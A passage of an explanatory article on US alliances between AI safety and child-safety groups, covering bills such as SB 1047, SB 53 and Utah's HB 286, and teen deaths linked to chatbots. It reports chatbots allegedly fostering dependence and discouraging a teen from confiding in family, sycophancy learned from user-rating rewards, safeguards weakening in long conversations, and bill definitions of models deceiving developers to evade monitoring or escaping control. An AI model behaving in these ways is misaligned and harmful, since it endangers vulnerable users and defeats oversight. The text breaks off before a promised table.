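# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and child-safety groups

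## The two movements and the laws they wanted

Since 2024, American child-safety groups and AI safety groups, which had mostly worked separately, have pushed for some of the same laws on artificial intelligence. Child-safety groups, such as Common Sense Media and Fairplay, try to protect minors from harmful technology. AI safety groups, such as Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, worry mainly that the most capable AI systems could do harm on a vast scale. The two began working together in response to companion chatbots, the deaths of several teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the dispute over whether states may regulate AI while Congress does not.

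A companion chatbot simulates friendship, romance or emotional support over continuing conversations. Some legal definitions are broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them, typically more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier risk is the danger of mass harm from such models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that its developers can no longer control. A companion chatbot can run on a frontier model or a much smaller one, so a law written for one of these categories may not cover the other.

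### Child-safety groups and the Kids Online Safety Act

Child-safety groups learned politics through campaigns to regulate social media. By July 2024, children's online safety had been a top priority for Common Sense Media for more than a decade, according to its *Legislation to Protect Kids’ Safety and Privacy on Social Media* (2024). Congress had passed no general child online safety law since 1998, when it restricted the personal information that companies could collect from children under 13.

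The groups put most of their hopes in the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Its central provision, a duty of care, would have required platforms popular with minors to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to them. *Senate passes bill to protect kids online* (Jalonick and Ortutay, 2024) lists the harms as bullying and violence, the promotion of suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, sexual exploitation, and advertisements for drugs, tobacco and alcohol. Platforms would also have had to start minors on the safest settings, let them switch off addictive features and personalised recommendations, and limit features such as autoplay that lengthen a session.

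Blumenthal and Blackburn wanted the burden to fall on companies, not parents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, preferred a law that would make app stores get a parent's approval whenever a teenager downloads an app. Meta's rule works only if somebody knows which users are teenagers. Methods of establishing a user's age, from software that estimates it to inspection of identity documents, are called age assurance. People usually call the strict, document-based kind age verification. The same disagreement has come up again with chatbots.

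Bereaved parents did much of the lobbying for the bill. While it was stalled for several months, its two sponsors worked closely with parents whose children had been harmed through cyberbullying, extortion, eating disorders or drug deals. One parent, Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old died by suicide after months of online bullying, urged every senator to vote for it.

The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill and compared it to book bans. Senator Ron Wyden voted no because he feared it would be used to censor health information for LGBTQ+ teenagers and to sue encryption services. Microsoft, X and Snap backed the bill, but NetChoice, a trade group that represents X and Snap, attacked it as unconstitutional censorship. Blumenthal and Blackburn had revised the text enough that the major LGBTQ+ groups did not oppose it, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024.

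After years of work by child-safety groups, the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously. But the House, where Republican leaders worried about free speech, never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025 with more than 75 co-sponsors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

### AI safety groups and SB 1047

AI safety groups began with concerns about harms that had not happened yet. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

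SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024, was the first serious attempt to turn this worry into American law. Its sponsors (in California, the groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. In June 2024, that number of operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, according to the most detailed public account of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

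Developers of such models would have had to guard against "critical harm", a term with an exact meaning in the bill:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
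- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that named the tests the developer would run. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. It would have legally protected employees who raised the alarm. The Attorney General would have brought the lawsuits, whereas a private right of action lets harmed people sue under a law themselves.

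Other states were then writing laws about existing harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted SB 1047 with Utah's rule that AI systems must disclose that they are artificial and with Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047's promoters knew that the risks it addressed could sound remote. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for one of the sponsors, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, since bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure were reason enough.

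Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, responded for the Future of Life Institute that the companies now had even more reason to think they were accountable to no one. Newsom's point holds for children, though he was not writing about them. By the committee's figures, no chatbot available to teenagers in mid-2024 was large enough for the bill to cover, and the death of a single user would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill.

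Child-safety groups mostly kept out of the fight over SB 1047. The committee's list of registered supporters in June 2024 includes many AI research organisations and start-ups and some unions and community groups, but no child-safety group. On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' organisation that campaigns on online safety among other things, urged Newsom to sign. Its director, Ailen Arreaza, did not mention chatbots. She wrote that parents were always "playing catch up", with social media as with gun violence, and that this time they could get ahead of a threat. The bill's sponsors later listed Parents Together among their supporters, alongside Hollywood artists and trade unions, in a press release that the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* reprints. Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns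 against the power of the big platforms, also praised the bill. Child-safety groups would use Arreaza's argument a year later.

### The quarrel over which harms count

An alliance looked unlikely in 2024 because campaigners on AI's present harms had spent the previous year or more attacking campaigners on extinction risk, who may also have attacked them. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen argued against what he called the "existential risk" camp. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. He described the camp as well-funded, well-connected and increasingly setting the terms of debate, and he repeated the charge that its warnings distracted the public from its own commercial stake in AI.

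Chen's more interesting objection was that making "safety" the goal would lead to technical remedies such as audits, evaluations and reporting rules. Companies could satisfy all of these, he argued, and still extract data and weaken workers, because nobody would have challenged the business itself. He compared this to the Truman administration, which, according to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, recast racial equality as a right to safety from lawless violence and so ended up modernising the police.

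In the weeks before the SB 1047 veto, *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) clarified the disagreement by contrasting two ideas of safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as protection from discrimination, bias and other harms that arise even when a system works as its makers intended. SB 1047 treated it as the prevention of rare disasters, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

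SB 1047 also met with contempt from the industry. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things." EA is effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on extinction risk, and the Center for AI Safety took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to it. Outsiders could easily dismiss a bill they associated with one small movement, so the bill's promoters had good reason to seek allies with no connection to that movement.

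The dispute hardly touched on children. Chen's examples of present harm concern workers, the climate and civil rights, and Wang's concern welfare systems and biased hiring. Child-safety groups belonged by temperament with the present-harm side, since they could point to identifiable victims and blamed the business model, but they had taken no part in the dispute and had no old positions to defend. Wang called AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different communities can share loosely and cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. That also describes what came next well, though he did not have it in mind.

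### What the coalition consists of

"Coalition" here means that groups from both movements sign the same letters, support each other's bills, put forward the same witnesses and help with the same lawsuits. No single organisation runs the alliance. Two California bills from 2025 show how this cooperation works.

SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor to SB 1047, would require the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers. Encode sponsored the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Common Sense Media as a supporter. On 24 September 2025, Encode AI and 22 other organisations, most of them concerned with children, young people or privacy, asked Newsom to sign it. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) argues for the bill almost entirely by analogy to social media.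 The signatories wrote that lawmakers failed to act fifteen years ago, that the same companies now lead in AI, and that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, could have come forward earlier with legal protection. The analogy is weaker than they suggested, because SB 53's duties concern catastrophic risk, and a similar law for social media would probably not have covered the gradual harm to teenagers that the letter describes.

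Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that reported favourably on SB 1047, wrote AB 1064 to stop companies offering companion chatbots to minors unless the products met basic safety requirements. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and its *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists Encode AI among the supporters, along with the state's paediatricians and the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group active in the chatbot lawsuits. Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom* (2025) reports an appeal for the bill from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, and 153 other parents who connected a child's death with social media or AI. Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed AB 1064.

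Both movements also need states to keep their power to legislate, so both oppose preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A carve-out, or savings clause, exempts some state laws, such as those that protect children. Conservative family organisations joined this fight in force in March 2026, when they launched the Alliance for a Better Future. The Daily Signal reported that the Alliance would spend at least eight figures that year and hoped to counter technology companies' efforts to remove state protections. At its launch, the Alliance spoke for children, workers and creators but did not discuss frontier risk.

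The main organisations are these:

- Common Sense Media, which James Steyer founded and runs, reviews media for families and is the most active child-safety lobby on chatbots in California.
- Fairplay campaigns against marketing and addictive design aimed at children, and lobbied hard for the Kids Online Safety Act.
- The Heat Initiative presses technology companies over the sexual exploitation of children on their services.
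- ParentsTogether Action speaks for a network of, by its own count, more than three million families.
- Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) organises parents locally against addictive technology.
- Design It For Us is a youth-led campaign for safer platforms, and one of the two lead signatories of the SB 53 letter.
- Encode AI began as a student movement and works on both frontier risk and harm to young people, more evenly than any other group here.
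- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the research body behind the 2023 extinction statement.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI.
- The Secure AI Project drafts and promotes state bills on frontier AI, and co-sponsored SB 53.
- The Tech Justice Law Project brings and supports lawsuits over harm from technology products, including chatbots.
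- The Alliance for a Better Future brings together conservative groups, among them the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Family Policy Alliance and the American Principles Project. Macias (2026), in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, also lists the Heritage Foundation, but The Daily Signal corrected its own report to say that Heritage is not part of it.

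### Turning points, 2024 to 2026

- 30 July 2024: the Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act, 91–3.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- October 2024: the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida 14-year-old, sues the maker of the companion chatbot he had used before his death.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99–1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
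- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 13 October 2025: Newsom vetoes AB 1064.
- March 2026: the Alliance for a Better Future launches, and California legislators propose a new chatbot bill.
- 29 June 2026: the House passes its own children's package, the KIDS Act, 267–117 and without a duty of care, as EDUCAUSE Review reported in *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026).
- 20 July 2026: President Trump meets Republican senators about an AI package that would include the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, according to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

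## Demands the two movements share and demands they do not

In 2025 the allied groups backed both SB 53, which addressed catastrophic risks, and AB 1064, which addressed harm to minors from companion chatbots. A company could have obeyed either bill while ignoring the danger the other addressed. The table below lists the movements' demands by policy tool.

| Tool | Child-safety side | AI safety side | Harm it would reach |
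|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Common Sense Media; 5Rights and its partners | Sponsors of SB 1047 | Whatever the tests look for |
| Published safety plans | Parents' groups behind Utah's HB 286 | Encode AI, Secure AI Project | Whatever risks the plan must cover |
| Independent audits | Common Sense Media | Sponsors of SB 1047 | Whatever the auditor must examine |
| Incident reports | Parents' groups behind HB 286; signatories of the SB 53 letter | Encode AI, Secure AI Project | Any harm or near miss that the law defines as an incident |
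| Whistleblower protection | Signatories of the SB 53 letter | Encode AI, Secure AI Project | Any danger that staff know about and managers hide |
| Liability | Lawsuits by families as well as by officials | SB 1047 left lawsuits to the Attorney General | Mostly harm to people who can be identified |
| Bans on products for minors | Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Encode AI, by supporting AB 1064 | Emotional dependence and self-harm among minors |
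| Age assurance | Common Sense Media | Not part of SB 1047 or SB 53 | None alone; it lets companies apply rules for minors |
| Limits on development | Not among the main groups' joint demands of 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Frontier risk, above all loss of control |

Both movements demand testing, safety plans, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, procedures a legislature can apply to any danger. Bans for minors and limits on AI development are not shared demands, because each addresses a specific danger.

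### Procedures that can serve both aims

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, wants AI models to be tested the way car seats are. A new car seat has to pass tests, he says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, and if the child goes through the car window, nobody can use that seat. He preferred the original version of AB 1064, which would have made developers put their products through a safety audit, to the "watered-down" version that reached Newsom. Weiss also thinks that testers who start with the general question of what harm a product does and how to stop it would protect more than just children.

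The car seat comparison is a good argument for testing before release, but it is less useful for deciding how to test a chatbot. A car seat has one job and one well-understood way to fail, whereas a chatbot can do harm slowly, over months of conversation. Testing for that kind of harm takes different skills from testing whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. A law could require both tests before release, but passing one would be no evidence that a model would pass the other.

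Bruce Reed, also of Common Sense Media, offers stronger evidence for the principle in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* Reed (2026) writes that deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of the American consumer safety regulator's first fire tests on pyjamas. That kind of evidence requires counting deaths, whereas people concerned with frontier risk want to prevent disasters from happening even once. In May 2026 Common Sense Media announced a Youth AI Safety Institute to test the AI products that children use most and publish the results. Reed noted that the dozen government institutes that test AI concentrate on national security, so the two movements may well end up with separate laboratories even though they agree about testing. The new institute's early backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so parents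 have some reason to ask how independent its ratings will be.

An independent audit, in which an outside body checks a company's safety practices, is an easier demand for the two movements to share. The company records which dangers it looks for and what it does about them. The auditor reads the records, questions staff, compares the company's practice with its promises, and reports to officials or the public. These steps are the same for any kind of danger, so one audit could cover both self-harm and bioweapons if the law named both. But an auditor has no reason to check for dangers the law leaves out. California's Adam's Law of 2026, for example, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, with summaries for the Attorney General, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), so its auditors would not ask about weapons.

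Incident reporting works similarly. A company that must report incidents within a fixed time needs a way to notice them, staff who decide what counts, and an office to report to. Once these exist for one kind of incident, adding another takes little extra work. AI safety groups may also benefit because harm to individual users is far more common than catastrophe and would give officials regular practice at reading reports and asking questions. Whistleblower protection applies even more broadly, since an engineer who sees managers skip a test needs the same protection whether the test concerned children or cyberattacks.

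Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes between regulating harms and regulating the process, and prefers the second because it can catch risks that nobody has thought of yet. In July 2026, the children's rights foundation 5Rights brought together more than 100 organisations that took a similar position. According to Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety*, they urged governments to require testing and accountability before deployment, and complained that current rules too often deal with individual harms after they happen.

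Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, doubts that child-safety laws will add up to a coherent system. He told Transformer that he was glad to see policymakers take child safety seriously, but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Companies would then have to follow several unconnected sets of rules, and some dangers would not be covered by any of them. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements for frontier companies that cover risks to children along with other risks. The industry's more familiar complaint about a patchwork concerns fifty states with fifty sets of rules, but the kind Brundage describes could arise within a single state. California, for example, already has one law for catastrophic risk and another for companion chatbots.

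### Tools that serve one aim

In November 2025 ten youth, family and consumer groups published joint recommendations on chatbots, which Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* reported first. The ten were:

- Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and The Anxious Generation, the author Jonathan Haidt's group;
- Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, which campaign for consumers;
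- American Compass, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Families and Technology, and All Girls Allowed.

The groups wanted companies to bar minors from chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans. They defined humanlike features as behaviour that could lead a person to believe the AI has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies would have to take reasonable steps to verify users' ages. Families could sue, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the rules. The groups were open to exempting therapeutic chatbots that regulators treat as medical devices or that patients use under a doctor's supervision.

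None of the ten was an AI safety group. The recommendations did not mention frontier risk or call for the procedures both movements want, such as published plans, incident reports or whistleblower protection. The alliance was already active in California by then, but these groups could write a complete programme for chatbots without it.

A ban of this kind can protect a 14-year-old from a chatbot that poses as a girlfriend. It does nothing about bioweapons, because the person who wants help with one is probably an adult and the ban leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged. It also doesn't address loss of control, because a model can escape its developer's supervision inside the company, before any customer uses it. It doesn't protect lonely adults either, which matters if Livingstone is right that adults are as susceptible to a chatbot's flattery as children are.

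Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids". It is not central to frontier regulation, which usually depends on how much computing a developer used. AI safety groups that join a campaign for a ban therefore enter a dispute over age assurance's effects on privacy and anonymity that they could otherwise avoid.

Both movements want companies to be liable for harm, but child-safety groups care much more about who can sue. The Young People's Alliance, founded by North Carolina high school students, promotes a bill with civil penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation and a right for families to seek $750 per user, with no cap on the total. When the alliance presented its proposals to a state task force on child deaths in November 2026, the Democratic senator Sydney Batch replied that $750 was "absolutely nothing" to a trillion-dollar company,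 PerezUribe Guinassi reports in *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable*. The threat of lawsuits can still work if there are many users and the harm repeats. It is weaker against a single catastrophe, because the damage might exceed what the company could pay, and a court could act only afterwards.

Limits on AI development are the demand furthest from the child-safety agenda. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, and the demand has since spread beyond AI safety groups. In September 2026, in Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state frontier laws asked the laboratories to work together to stop their rush from causing a catastrophe. Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 online creators launched on 3 October, calls for an international agreement to slow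 AI down. Its reasons include the effects on children, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Those effects are a poor argument for a slowdown, though, because slowing frontier development would not change the chatbots that teenagers already use, unless it also slowed the release of new products.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former sales manager at Google, tried to combine the two agendas in one bill, HB 286. He drafted it with "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", according to the announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The announcement also put support among Utah voters at 90%, a figure that warrants some caution because it comes from the bill's own publicity.

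The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version that went to the House, defined a frontier developer as one that had used, or begun to use, at least 10^26 operations to train a model. A large frontier developer also had annual revenue of at least $500 million, counting its affiliates. The bill defined a covered chatbot as one that held humanlike conversations, was foreseeably likely to attract minors, and had at least a million monthly users.

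Every large frontier developer would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as foreseeable and material risks that a model would contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do so in one of three ways:

- by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
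- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill would also have required a large frontier developer that ran a covered chatbot to have a child protection plan. The plan would have had to address the risk of the chatbot treating even one minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including through self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

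The two plans shared most of their contents. In both, the developer had to explain how it applied recognised standards, assessed and reduced risks, used third parties to check its work, and responded to incidents. The public safety plan also had to cover the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and dangers from models that the company used only internally. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer would have had to publish summaries of its assessments. It did not have to undergo an independent audit or get an outside body to approve the result.

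Incident reporting linked the bill's two halves most closely. Developers would have had 15 days to report child safety incidents and critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A child safety incident meant harmful behaviour by a chatbot towards a minor, as defined above. A critical safety incident could be the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have had to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline did not apply to child safety incidents, a strange gap in a bill that its sponsor promoted with the story of a teenager's death.

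Under HB 286, the Attorney General could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees who suffered retaliation for raising concerns could have sued for their jobs back and double their lost pay, but families had no right to sue. The child protection plan applied only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company's companion app would have escaped the bill altogether, however many teenagers used it. HB 286 was essentially a frontier AI bill with child protections added, which is close to the arrangement Brundage favours, but it left out some of the products that worried child-safety groups most.

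The House committee hearing on 27 January 2026 showed the alliance in practice. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record that Fiefia presented the bill with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project. Speakers from six organisations supported it, including Utah Parents United, Smartphone Free Childhood US and the Digital Childhood Institute. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the Abundance Institute opposed it. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

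Fiefia told the committee that OpenAI had rushed out the model Adam Raine was using to keep pace with a competitor. "This was a business decision that put speed and market pressure ahead of safety," he said, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*. This is the best argument for putting the two plans in one bill, because if competition leads a company to hurry its tests, it affects all of them, including those for weapons. However, Fiefia was repeating one side's account of a case still in dispute, and a published plan would not by itself have slowed the release.

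On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an "unfixable bill". The one-page letter gave no legal reason, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them. The advocacy group Parents RISE! protested that Washington officials were trying to kill what it considered the "bare minimum".

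Governor Spencer Cox defended Utah's right to legislate, but he defended the bill's child-safety half more strongly than its frontier AI half. In KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he said it was "one thing" for a company to develop its model in a race against China, but that he would get involved if it sold sexualised chatbots to children in Utah. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws made a similar distinction by exempting child safety. Combining the two subjects brought parents' groups to the defence of Fiefia's frontier bill, but it also exposed a child protection plan to an attack that a bill about children alone might have avoided.

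HB 286 never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died there. The House "circled" the bill (set it aside) on 5 February, sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and filed it among the failed bills on 6 March, according to the list of actions in PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026). The first delay therefore came a week before the White House's letter, although UPR gives the events in the opposite order. The White House may have objected privately before it wrote, and its letter probably explains why the bill never came back, but the letter cannot explain the whole delay. The report of a Senate defeat may come from confusion with HB 438, a separate bill on companion chatbots that passed the House 68–1 and fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

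The defeat did Fiefia little harm with Republican voters. On 23 June he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will enter the state senate in 2027.

### The youth demands of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 a youth-led AI safety group published its own demands. According to *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026), its top goals were to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own laws, protect people against digital fakes, and promote design that helps and protects them. The ten groups of November 2025 had left out catastrophic risk, which young people themselves now made a leading demand. Combining catastrophic risk with child safety was not new. Encode AI, which is also youth-led, lists both preventing catastrophe and keeping children and families safe online in *Our values and priorities*.

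The four goals are much less specific than the previous year's recommendations. Every AI safety group wants to prevent catastrophic risk, but they disagree about whether that requires published plans, outside audits or a halt to development. The goals also leave out the November 2025 groups' three most specific demands, which were the adults-only rule, age checks and the right of families to sue.

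## Teenagers harmed by chatbots as evidence about control of AI

Campaigners who combine child safety with catastrophic risk need a reason to connect the two. They usually argue from the companies' record: if a company could not stop its chatbot from harming a teenager, people should doubt its promises about much more powerful systems. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies train models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict or explain.
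2. The safeguards on those models failed with vulnerable teenagers.
3. The companies knew about the weaknesses, or could have known.
4. Their assurances about more powerful systems therefore deserve less trust.

Nate Soares made a version of this argument in September 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports that he took the case as a sign of fundamental problems with controlling the technology. Soares said the chatbot's creators had not intended its behaviour. In Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*, he called the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AI became smarter.

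### What the families allege

The public knows these cases mainly through lawsuits, and a complaint gives one side's selection of the evidence.

Megan Garcia says her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, spent his last months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She told a Senate subcommittee that she had thought he was using "something like a video game" (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). Garcia agreed to settle her lawsuit against the app's maker and Google in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

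Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after she opened a Character.AI account. Her family alleges that she became intensely dependent on a chatbot called "Hero", that its role-play and constant affirmation cut her off from them, and that the app gave parents no way to oversee its use.

Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. The fullest public account of any of these cases is the *First Amended Complaint* filed by his family's lawyers, Edelson PC. It alleges that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day with ChatGPT, which discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's moderation software scores each message for the probability that it concerns self-harm. It allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly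 rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but OpenAI never ended a conversation.

The lawyers also allege that the software gave an image Adam sent on the night he died a self-harm score of 0%. If they are right, OpenAI's software missed an obvious danger in the image, and when it did recognise danger in his messages, nothing happened as a result.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The two sides'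 numbers are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still continue the conversation. The family objects mainly that ChatGPT continued.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024, when the company instructed it to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyers see this as a way to keep users engaged. OpenAI may instead have meant to help, since a person in despair who gets a flat refusal may feel abandoned. But a chatbot that is not allowed to quit the conversation needs some other way to bring in a human being, and Adam's parents say that nobody alerted them.

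### Why chatbots learn to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training can produce it. The developer starts with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, tunes it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and whether users like it. If users like agreement, training rewards it, and the model learns to agree with people who are mistaken or in distress.

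On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update, so the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

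This episode supports the first three steps of the argument without relying on claims made by lawyers. OpenAI chose a reward and got behaviour it had not asked for. Its testers noticed something wrong, but the company gave more weight to positive feedback from users. The update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, though, because he died two weeks before its release. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it described his conversations, but OpenAI was writing about the later version. The company also said that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so earlier versions probably had a milder form of the problem.

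### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

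OpenAI did not explain why this happens. A likely reason is that a chatbot writes each reply in response to the whole conversation so far. In a long conversation, most of that text is the user's views and the chatbot's sympathetic answers, and the model tends to continue in the same way. Testing may also have missed the problem. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-question test about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on one with longer dialogues. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

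Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested chatbots on mental health in November 2025. The chatbots gave good, apparently scripted answers to single questions, but in longer conversations they missed hints and their safeguards weakened.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *SPINE*. They had one AI model play a user who is sure of something untrue and keeps objecting, with a new argument each time, until the chatbot gives in or has replied 25 times. Half of the 200 starting questions assumed a false factual claim and half assumed a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each commercial model endorsed the user's error.

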